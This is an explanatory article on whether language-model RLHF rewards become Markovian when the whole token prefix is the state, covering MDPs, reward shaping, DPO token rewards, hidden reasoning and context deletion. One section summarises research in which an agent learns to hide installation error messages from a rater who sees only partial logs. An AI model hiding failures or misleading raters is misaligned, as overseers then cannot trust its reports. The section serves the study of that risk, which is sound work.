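# Are language-model rewards non-Markovian once the whole token prefix is the state?

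## What is a Markovian reward, and why would a language model's reward not be one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the agent's current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier states or actions that the current state does not record. The term is named after Andrey Markov, a mathematician who studied random processes whose next step depends only on the present one.

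Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the reward often comes from a reward model, a second neural network that gives each whole response a single score. Whether this reward is Markovian depends on what the state contains. It looks like a standard case of a non-Markovian reward because the score can depend on something the language model wrote hundreds of tokens earlier (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

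### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often with some randomness. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the transition is whatever the physics of the room does next. The reward is 1 when the temperature lies within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode,

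$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

An MDP assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) call this property memorylessness in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. An MDP also assumes that the reward is a function of the current state and action alone. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

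What the assumptions buy is a recursion. Write $v^*(s)$ for the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Then the Bellman equation says

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\, v^*(s') \Big],$$

with $Tr(s,a,s')$ the probability of moving to $s'$. An algorithm can therefore work out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. This makes sense only if $R(s,a)$ is the same number whatever happened before. In the discounted case with no final step, as Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, recall, some optimal policy looks at nothing except the current state, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting. A non-Markovian reward removes that guarantee. In its general form it is a function from every finite sequence of states and actions to a number, and Gaon and Brafman consider that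 definition too complex for practical use. They confine themselves to rewards that a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, can track.

### The coffee robot

Their opening example is a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. Suppose the state records only current requests and current deliveries. If the robot brings a cup at ten past nine, it earns a reward if somebody asked for coffee at nine, but nothing if nobody asked. The state and the action at ten past nine are the same in both cases, because nobody is asking at that moment. No function of the state and the action can return both values, so the reward is non-Markovian under this description of the state.

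A learner that does not account for this will average over the occasions with and without an order. If an order is outstanding on a fraction $p$ of the robot's visits to that state, and filling it earns a reward of 1, then bringing coffee appears to be worth $p$. The robot compares $p$ with the penalty for making a cup and does the same thing every time. Gaon and Brafman note that, depending on how often people ask for coffee and how large the penalty is, the agent may learn to make it always or never, whatever the user requests.

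We can make the reward Markovian by adding a variable to the state that records whether there is an unserved order. A request switches the variable on and a delivery switches it off. The reward is now 1 if the robot brings coffee while the variable is on, and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the current state and action. The transitions also remain memoryless, because the robot can update the variable from its old value and what it sees now. The task itself has not changed. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on the choice of state, and a claim that a reward is non-Markovian is incomplete without a specified state.

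Gaon and Brafman hold that the state can always be enlarged in this way except in pathological cases. Their algorithms address the harder problem in which the agent is not told the reward rule. It stores the histories that led to a reward and those that did not, fits an automaton that separates them, and adds the automaton's state to its own.

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on the choice of state, which also explains two seemingly conflicting remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field. Murphy writes that in general the reward function will need to be non-Markovian. His example is a Minecraft agent with a goal such as shearing a sheep for wool, where a single state or transition may not show whether the agent has succeeded. One such agent uses a trained reward model that reads the last several video frames together with the text of the goal. In a footnote,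 Murphy also calls the Markov assumption harmless, because the state can always be expanded to include the past. The remarks are consistent because the first takes the state as given and the second lets the modeller choose it.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with annotators comparing two responses to a prompt $x$ and saying which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the human judge preferred that response.

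The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred over the other is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to about 0.73, and a lead of 2 to about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The label also applies to the response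 as a whole, so it doesn't identify which sentence caused a response to be rejected.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, the network reads the prompt and the response, and the extra layer turns the internal vector at the last token, typically the end-of-sequence marker, into one number. That vector is large (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues). The network computes it from the whole prompt and response, so the score depends on the whole text even though it is read at the last token.

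When the reward model is used to train a language model, its score serves as a terminal reward, which is zero at every token until the response ends and then $r(x,y)$. RLHF usually sets the discount factor to 1, so the return from the reward model equals that final score. Developers often add a penalty at each token for drifting away from the original language model, so the total reward is rarely zero before the response ends. The penalty is a separate term, and the reward model's score is still given only at the end.

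Suppose a user asks whether a museum is worth visiting on a Monday, and two responses both end with the sentence "So Monday morning is a good time to go." One begins by saying that the museum opens every day, and the other by saying that it closes on Mondays. An attentive annotator will mark down the second response for contradicting itself, and a reward model that has learned well from such annotators will give it a lower score. If the state were only the latest token, or even the latest sentence, then equal states and equal actions would earn different rewards, as with the two cups of coffee, because the state would leave out the opening sentence, which corresponds to the forgotten order.

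If the state were only the latest token, the transitions would still be memoryless, because the next state is the token the language model has just chosen. Only the reward would violate the Markov assumption. But hardly anyone would propose this state for a language model, which chooses each token based on the text before it. Whether the reward is non-Markovian in practice depends on the states researchers actually use.

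### Three descriptions of the same procedure

The literature describes RLHF as a single choice of a whole response, as a process the agent only partly observes, or as a sequence of token choices. The data, reward model and responses can be identical in all three. The descriptions differ in which part of the decision problem contains the text, such as the action or the state.

The single-choice description is called a contextual bandit. The agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, and its action doesn't affect which context comes next. Murphy's example is a system that picks an advertisement for a web page. Liu and colleagues write that many RLHF methods "treat alignment as a contextual bandit problem", in which the prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and prompts are independent of one another. Lambert likewise lists the absence of state transitions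 as one way RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models with rule-based rewards, uses the same setup but calls it a response-level MDP, with the prompt as the state and an episode one step long.

"Non-Markovian" does not fit the bandit description, because the reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the current state $x$ and the current action $y$, and there is no earlier step. The museum contradiction is inside the action. This description does not represent individual tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) criticizes it for this, because a bandit policy maps a prompt to a distribution over whole sentences and so misses the fact that a language model writes one token after another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the same feature as an advantage, because the agent does not need to explore dynamics that are deterministic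 anyway.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the reward depends on the state of the world, but the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes token-by-token language generation as a POMDP in which "the observation is a history of tokens". *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) contains the same definition almost word for word. The definition writes the reward as $R(s_t,a_t)$, so the reward is Markovian relative to the hidden state, but it may be non-Markovian relative to the observations if they lack something the reward depends on.

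The definition doesn't specify anything in the state that is missing from the token history, so it is unclear whether anything is missing. If nothing is, the POMDP is an ordinary MDP, which Murphy treats as the special case where the observation reveals the state. Lambert and colleagues then call the full sequence the action and the problem a contextual bandit, so the passage supports two answers to whether there are earlier steps for the reward to depend on.

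Gilbert and colleagues distinguish the state, which is the text of the conversation, from the observation, which is the part of that text that fits into the context window, the longest stretch a language model can read at once. Suppose that a conversation outgrows the window, and the user gives a thumbs-down at the end because of a promise near the beginning. The reward then depends on text that is no longer in the window, so it is non-Markovian relative to the window. They also remark that language models "are not Markovian in an exact sense", but they do not explain that sense, and the remark is about the models, so we cannot conclude anything about the reward from it.

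The remaining description is the token-level decision process, which *From r to Q* (2024) defines as an MDP whose state space "consists of all tokens generated so far", including the prompt. This text is the prefix. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the same process as filling a row of slots as long as the context window. Each action fills the first empty slot until the model produces a stop token or runs out of room.

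Moving from the bandit to tokens does not by itself change the reward. *DPO Meets PPO* uses the move to replace the sentence-level score with rewards for single tokens, but that is a separate decision. The 2023 survey keeps one reward at the end in both views and calls the feedback sparse in both. If the terminal reward stays the same, "non-Markovian" again does not apply, but for a different reason than in the bandit: the state now includes the text behind the museum contradiction. When the end-of-sequence marker arrives, one prefix contains the sentence about Monday closing and the other does not, so the two responses are in different states even though they have the same last token.

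## Does taking the whole prefix as the state make the reward Markovian?

Yes, taking the whole prefix as the state makes any score that depends only on the prompt and the response a function of the last state and the last action. This is true even of a reward that no developer would want, so we learn almost nothing from it about language-model rewards in particular.

### The construction

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. In the token-level decision process, the state before token $t$ is the prefix

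$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the action $a_t$ is the token $y_t$, and the next state is $s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$. The terminal reward is

$$R(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < T, \\ r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the process this way and points out that all the randomness lies in the policy, because appending a token has only one possible outcome. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of a state, uses the same process but writes the reward as a function of the state that the last token leads to. This makes no difference, since $s_t$ and $a_t$ determine that state.

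The proof is as follows. The prefix $s_t$ followed by the token $a_t$ is the text $(x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$. That text determines whether the response has ended and, if so, what $r(x,y)$ is, so the reward is a function of $s_t$ and $a_t$ alone. (A limit on the length of the response causes no trouble, because the prefix also fixes how many tokens the model has written.)

Murphy remarks that taking the whole prefix as the state "restores the Markov property". He then writes the probability of a response as a product of token probabilities, and the training objective in the standard form for an MDP. The construction is useful because value functions, the Bellman equation and algorithms that expect a reward at every step all apply.

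The usual penalty for drifting from the original language model is also Markovian at any given point in training if the state is the whole prefix. For each token, the penalty is proportional to $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one. Both probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so the penalty would not be Markovian if the state were only the latest token.

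*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also describes methods in which each action is a whole reasoning step rather than a single token. The set of possible actions is then infinite, unlike a finite token vocabulary. The state still contains all the earlier text, and the proof still holds with "step" in place of "token".

### Counting ones

Suppose every response is a string of three tokens, each a 0 or a 1. Because the length is fixed, we need no end-of-sequence marker. The reward is 1 if the number of 1s is even and 0 if it is odd.

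The last token does not determine the reward. The responses 011 and 001 both end in 1, but 011 contains two 1s and earns 1, while 001 contains one and earns 0. The last two tokens do not determine it either, since 011 and 111 both end in 11, but 011 earns 1 and 111 earns 0.

Now take the prefix as the state, leaving out the prompt because it is the same throughout. The model has to choose a token in seven states: the empty prefix, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each allows two tokens, so a complete list of rewards has 14 entries. The six entries for the first and second tokens are all 0, and these are the other eight:

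| Prefix before the last token | Reward for writing 0 | Reward for writing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

Every combination of prefix and token has exactly one reward, so the reward is Markovian. The responses 011 and 001 no longer conflict, because the final 1 follows 01 in the first and 00 in the second.

The argument doesn't depend on the even-count rule, so it holds however we fill in the eight entries. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to fill them with 0s and 1s. One rewards only the response 010, and we could choose another by tossing a coin eight times. All 256 are Markovian for the same reason.

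In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), the reward may be any function of the sequence of states so far. If we take that sequence as the new state, any such reward becomes a function of the current state. This is history augmentation, and taking the token prefix as the state applies it to text. Gaon and Brafman make an exception for pathological cases, but it does not apply to finite histories if the state may be the history itself.

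When the state is the whole prefix, a reward can fail to be Markovian only if it depends on something outside the text. The Markov property therefore doesn't distinguish between rewards that depend only on the text. For example, a reward for true answers and a reward for an even number of commas are both Markovian.

### Any score is also a sum over tokens

An agent in an MDP maximizes a sum of rewards, one for each step. This doesn't restrict how a whole response can be scored either, even though the quality of an essay is hardly the sum of the qualities of its words.

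Let $V$ be any function that assigns a number to every prefix and equals $r(x,y)$ on complete responses. Then

$$r(x,y) = V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \big].$$

In the sum, the value of each unfinished prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the complete response, $r(x,y)$, remains. Each bracket depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, so we can treat it as the reward for token $t$. The term $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, which the model does not choose.

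We are free to pick $V$ on unfinished prefixes, and each choice gives a different reward for each token. Here are three for the even-count example:

| Value of an unfinished prefix | Value of the empty prefix | Token rewards for 011 | Token rewards for 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 if the count so far is even, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0, −1, 1 | 0, 0, −1 |
| Expected score if coin tosses supply the remaining tokens | 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, −1/2 |

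In every row, the value of the empty prefix plus the token rewards is 1 for 011 and 0 for 001. The rows differ in which token gets the credit. The second token of 011 has a reward of 0 in two rows and −1 in the other. Less sensible prefix values also give the same totals. If we set $V(01) = 1000$ and leave the other unfinished prefixes at 0, the second token of 011 has a reward of 1,000 and the third has a reward of −999.

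Could preference data tell us which of these token rewards is the right one? In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues prove that it cannot. They call two token rewards $R$ and $R'$ equivalent if some function $\Phi$ on states, called a potential, satisfies

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The rewards in the table are all equivalent in this sense. We get each of them from the terminal reward by setting $\Phi$ to $V$ on unfinished prefixes and to 0 on finished ones.

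Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that equivalent rewards also predict the same human choices. They use the Bradley-Terry model, scoring each response by the sum of its token rewards. Changing $R$ to $R'$ changes that sum by $\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(x)$. The first term is 0 because the response has ended. The second is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one sum from the other. In the table, the token rewards of 011 add up to 1 more than those of 001 on every row, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers 011 is always about 0.73. More comparisons of whole responses to the same prompt would not help us choose between the rows.

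A training method can still settle on one of the equivalent rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of the form

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. A token earns a positive reward if training has made it more likely after that prefix, and a negative one if training has made it less likely. The potential that leads to this form is the optimal value function, which gives the best return still available from each prefix once the penalty is included.

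Rafailov and colleagues also examined these token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For one post, about a job offer at 38k, they took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the training labels had covered only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few hand-picked posts, and they themselves call for a larger study. Equivalent rewards would also have fitted the same comparisons, so the labels alone cannot explain why the rewards changed at those words, and the form of the DPO reward must have contributed.

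### What a reward for each token can add

Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but one may be much easier to learn from. Zhong and colleagues argue this in *DPO Meets PPO* with a theorem and experiments.

In the theorem, a strong language model provides the rewards. The score of a response is its log-probability under this model, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and responses are $H$ tokens long, a learner that sees only the total for each response must try all $A^H$ of them to be sure of finding the best. If the learner instead sees every token's log-probability, and at least one response has probability $A^{-\xi}$ or more, it needs only $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ samples.

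The learner needs fewer samples because it can rule out many responses at once. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their running total can only stay level or fall as the response grows. Once the probability of a prefix drops below $A^{-\xi}$, no continuation of it can be the best response, so the learner can discard them all. In the paper's example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, responses of length 3 and $\xi = 1$, four samples are enough instead of eight.

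Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage of the token-level process over the contextual bandit. I think the advantage comes from the extra numbers the learner receives. If we use the token-level process but keep the terminal reward, the learner still receives one total per response and still needs $A^H$ samples. Some ways of splitting the score would not allow the same shortcut either. With the coin-toss values in the table above, the running total does not change until the last token, so the learner could not discard anything early.

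The experiments use Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO and then gives each token its DPO reward during further training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RTO also adds a score from a small reward model at the last token. Zhong and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B and compared several ways of assigning the reward. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and Arena-Hard, corrected for style. In both benchmarks, another language model judges the responses.

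| Method | How the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model's score at the last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | All of RTO's token rewards at the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | RTO's token rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | At every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RS-PPO | At every token, with the DPO part taken back at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

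RS-PPO uses a telescoping reward of the kind described above. It adds the DPO reward at every token and subtracts the sum of these rewards at the last token, so the total is the small reward model's score. The potential of an unfinished prefix is the sum of the DPO rewards so far. In theory this doesn't change the best policy, yet RS-PPO did about as well as RTO and far better than PPO on AlpacaEval 2. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO rewards help mainly because they arrive early, and that their effect on the total matters less.

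The comparison between RS-PPO and PPO is somewhat confounded by reward model size, because PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RS-PPO used one with 1 billion. DDPO and RTO are a better comparison because they give the same total reward at different times. RTO scores higher by about 6 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. RTO also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

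*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses the same prefix states to argue that token rewards are unnecessary. It notes that defining a reward for every token may take a lot of work or even be infeasible in tasks such as mathematical reasoning, and it offers a theorem that needs only each response's total reward. I don't see a conflict with the results above, because the total is enough to define the best policy, while Zhong and colleagues measured how well a model learns from a limited amount of training.

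However, some ways of dividing a score among tokens give a non-Markovian reward. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan and colleagues divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each token when it computes the score. Both the weights and the score come from the finished response, so a token's share depends on later tokens that are not in the prefix. If the language model always picks its most likely token, the prefix determines the rest of the response, and Chan and colleagues define their reward in terms of that completion. If the model samples its tokens, the same prefix and token can lead to different shares in different episodes, and they suggest taking expectations over the completions.

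### A tree of prefixes

With the prefix as the state, the terminal reward still arrives only once, so the learner still has to work out which tokens mattered.

For a given prompt, the states form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves. Each step adds a token, so the model never returns to a state within an episode. Every prefix beyond the prompt has exactly one predecessor, the same prefix without its last token, so two different histories never lead to the same state.

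The tree shape makes some proofs easier. Rafailov and colleagues use it to show that different token rewards have different optimal Q-functions, where the optimal Q-function gives the best total future reward after writing a given token in a given state. Suppose two different rewards had the same optimal Q-function. Working backwards from the tips of the tree, we reach a first place where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the value of the next state is the same for both, and the Q-functions must differ at that place, which contradicts the assumption. The argument would fail if the model could return to an earlier state, because "later" would no longer have a clear meaning. Equivalent rewards can still share an optimal policy, because adding a potential shifts the Q-values of all tokens after a given prefix by the same amount, and the policy depends only on the differences between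 them.

Going back to any point in the tree is also easy, whereas a robot that has spilled coffee can't return to the state before the spill. Murphy describes a method called VinePPO that feeds a partial response back to the language model, samples several completions and averages their scores to estimate the prefix's value. Murphy adds that the method is slow.

The disadvantage is that every prefix becomes a separate state, even when two prefixes have the same rewards. The coffee robot's extra variable groups all the mornings when somebody is still waiting for a cup, so what the robot learns on one of them applies to the rest. In the even-count example, the prefixes 01 and 10 have identical rows in the table of rewards, but a learner that fills in the table one entry at a time has to learn both. Each extra token in the response also doubles the number of final entries. *Consistent Aggregation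 of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns of the same growth when the state is a full history, and its own problem needs only one extra number per objective.

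## When does the prefix leave out something the reward depends on?

The proof that a prefix state makes the reward Markovian assumes that the score depends only on the prompt and the response. In practice, the score can also depend on the rater's mood, text the system has deleted, files whose contents never appeared in the prefix, or other responses.

A reward can depend on something the prefix leaves out and still fit an MDP, which allows random rewards provided that the current state and action determine their average. If the average reward after a given prefix and token is the same under every policy, that average is a Markovian reward. Otherwise, the same text has different expected rewards depending on how the model came to write it.

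### The rater's state of mind

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model a person whose internal state changes as they read. This internal state might be an emotion, such as amusement or frustration, or a number from 0 to 1 for their confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent response. At step $h$, the internal state $u_h$ is drawn from a distribution $w_h$ that may depend on all the text so far and on all earlier internal states. The reward is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$, and the person's feedback, such as a thumbs-up, depends on that reward.

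The language model never observes $u_h$. Lemma 1 in the paper shows that we can average it out. Let $\tau_h$ be the observed history up to and including the action $a_h$, and let $g_h(\tau_h)$ be the distribution of $u_h$ given that history. Then the expected total reward does not change if we replace each reward with

$$\bar r_h(\tau_h) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim g_h(\tau_h)}\big[r_h(s_h, u, a_h)\big].$$

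We can prove the result one step at a time because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. If we group the episodes by their observed history, then within each group $s_h$ and $a_h$ are fixed and only $u_h$ varies, so the average reward is $\bar r_h(\tau_h)$. Averaging over the groups gives the expected reward for that step. For text, the observed history is the prefix plus the latest token, so $\bar r_h$ depends only on the state and the action.

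Suppose a response opens with a joke that amuses 70% of raters and annoys the rest. Amused raters give a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 and annoyed ones with probability 0.4. Individual ratings vary, but the response earns a thumbs-up with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$, whichever policy wrote it. For most of their results, Kausik and colleagues assume that the history determines the internal state exactly, which makes the reward itself a function of the history.

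They call such rewards non-Markovian, but the state in their language-model example is already the text so far, so the averaged reward is Markovian.

The lemma has a condition, which is that the policy must choose each action from the observed history alone. To see why, write the probability of a history together with the internal states, for a given prompt:

$$P(\tau_h, u_1, \dots, u_h) = \prod_{t=1}^{h} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; \prod_{t=1}^{h} w_t(u_t \mid \text{text and internal states so far}).$$

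The prefix $s_t$ contains the whole observed history. For a fixed history, the policy's factors are the same whatever the internal states $u$ were, so they cancel when we compute the distribution of $u_h$ given $\tau_h$. That distribution depends on the person and the text, but not on the policy. If the model could see the reader's face through a camera and adjusted its text accordingly, but the record left out the camera's input, the policy's factors would vary with $u$ and would no longer cancel.

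The prefix also covers only the current episode, but a rater may still be irritated by the previous response when rating the next one. If the same policy wrote both, the average rating of the second response depends on how that policy tends to respond, which the prefix doesn't record.

### Reasoning that the record omits

Many language models write out reasoning before their answer, and the system removes that reasoning before anyone rates the answer. This can violate the condition in Lemma 1.

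Suppose a user asks whether to visit a museum today, and the museum is open on half of all days. In its reasoning, the model looks up today's hours and writes O for open or C for closed. It then answers "Go" or "Stay home". The system deletes the reasoning, and the user gives a reward of 1 if the advice was right and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy answers "Go" with probability $a$ after O and $b$ after C. The museum is open in a fraction $a/(a+b)$ of the conversations whose visible answer is "Go", so the average reward for that answer is $a/(a+b)$.

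| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | Average reward for "Go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lookup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "Go" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Contradicts the lookup | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The visible text is identical on every row, so no function of it can give all three averages. If we keep the reasoning in the state, "Go" earns 1 after O and 0 after C under every policy, so a single reward function is enough. The user still doesn't need to see the reasoning, because the state used for training can contain more than the rater sees.

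Reinforcement learning on reasoning models normally keeps the reasoning in the state. The risk is greater when a developer fits a reward model to visible transcripts and then uses it on another policy. If the transcripts come from a model that follows the lookup, the reward model learns to give "Go" a score of 1. For a policy that always answers "Go", that score is 0.5 too high.

The state can leave out the reasoning if the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the visible answer. According to *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), this is typical of training with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer every day, unlike the question about the museum. If the reward also depends on the quality of the reasoning, which the paper allows for, the state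 must include the reasoning.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a language model works with software tools or web pages, the person rating it often sees only some of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. The agent observes the full state, while the person sees only observations and forms a belief about what happened. Suppose the sequence of states $\vec s$ always produces the same observations $O(\vec s)$, and let $G$ be the true return. Standard RLHF then learns, up to an additive constant,

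$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s'),$$

where $B$ is the probability the person assigns to each possible sequence after seeing the observations.

As long as $B$ doesn't change, $G_{\text{obs}}$ depends only on what the person saw, so it is also a function of the complete record. The learned reward is Markovian relative to that record, but it may be the wrong reward.

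In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install CUDA, a piece of graphics software. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that the installation failed or that the agent never attempted it. Suppose a failure is worth −5 and a skipped installation 0. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure will value the log at −0.5. A visible error message gets −5, so the agent gains 4.5 by hiding a failure, although the installation failed either way. In simulations of the example, Lang and colleagues varied the person's belief and the penalty for hiding errors. The learned policy switched between hiding errors and ordinary logging exactly where their calculation predicted.

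They also prove a general result for observations without randomness. Suppose one policy is optimal for $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not for the true return, and another is optimal for the true return but not for $G_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the second policy, the first must either make the person overestimate its return more on average, or reduce the person's underestimation while achieving a lower true return. An agent does the latter if, for example, it prints a long log the person doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked.

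The rating is a function of the log because the rater's belief is fixed. Lang and colleagues briefly discuss a rater who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, though they call this unrealistic. This rater's ratings are correct on average for every policy. But the rating of an empty log is now 0 if the policy always skips the installation and −5 if it always hides a failure, so it depends on the policy as well as the log. It still isn't a function of the full record, because the rater gives a skipped installation and a hidden failure the same rating, and that rating changes with the policy. A rater who gradually learns that an agent hides its errors comes somewhat closer to this case.

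### Text dropped from the context

On a long task, the early text may no longer fit in the context window, or keeping it there may take too much compute. Many systems therefore delete or shorten it. The full log may still exist, so we could take either the log or the shortened context as the state.

Lemma 1 still applies relative to the full log, because a policy that acts on the shortened context also acts on the log, provided the log contains any summaries the policy used. The expected reward is then a function of the log, but not necessarily of the shortened context. For example, if the system deletes the opening of the earlier response that ends "So Monday morning is a good time to go", the average score depends on how often this policy opens by saying that the museum closes on Mondays.

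*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) presents Delethink, a method that deliberately deletes text because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the text's length. The model reasons in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, it starts again with the question, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000 tokens it wrote. It can write up to 24,000 tokens in five chunks. "Markovian" in the title refers to the limited text from which the model continues. Aghajohari and colleagues note that the ordinary process already has the Markov property, but its state grows without limit.

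The reward is 1 for a correct answer within the token budget and 0 otherwise. The system always keeps the question, and the answer comes at the end of the last chunk, so the shortened context is enough to determine this reward. It would not be enough if the grader also checked for contradictions between chunks. The shortened context also omits the number of chunks remaining, so two identical contexts, one in the second chunk and one in the fifth, offer the same immediate rewards but different chances of finishing. Adding a chunk counter to the state would fix this.

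Aghajohari and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly on competition mathematics, one with Delethink and the other with the full 24,000-token prefix. Delethink matched or exceeded the accuracy of the full-prefix version. Delethink with 2,000-token chunks did worse, but still improved on the starting model. For reasoning that averages 96,000 tokens, they estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 months with the full prefix.

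They then tried to break the method with crosswords, where deleting text can remove words the model has already found. Larger models without Delethink training remained competitive, but the method's limits were visible. A model can therefore often continue well from a small part of its own text. But the reward in these experiments depended only on the answer, so they provide little evidence about rewards that depend on the deleted text.

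Kausik and colleagues give an example where forgetting does reduce the reward. The agent observes a state that starts red and is red or green with equal probability at each later step. It earns 1 if it waits until green first appears and presses a button at every step from then on. It can always succeed if it remembers whether green has appeared, but at most three quarters of the time if it knows only the current colour and the step number. At the third step, for instance, it may see red without knowing whether the second step was green, and it should press the button only if it was.

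Other systems replace old text with a summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes a summary when space runs low, then continues from that summary and the most recent turns. The summary's tokens count as actions in training, so the agent can learn to write better summaries. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, each summary is the agent's only record of the text it replaces, and the next summary builds on that record. If a summary leaves out a user's early request, a later reward for fulfilling that request depends on something the agent no longer has. Training usually rewards only success on the whole task, but *RECAP* (2026) adds a separate learning signal for the effect of each summary.

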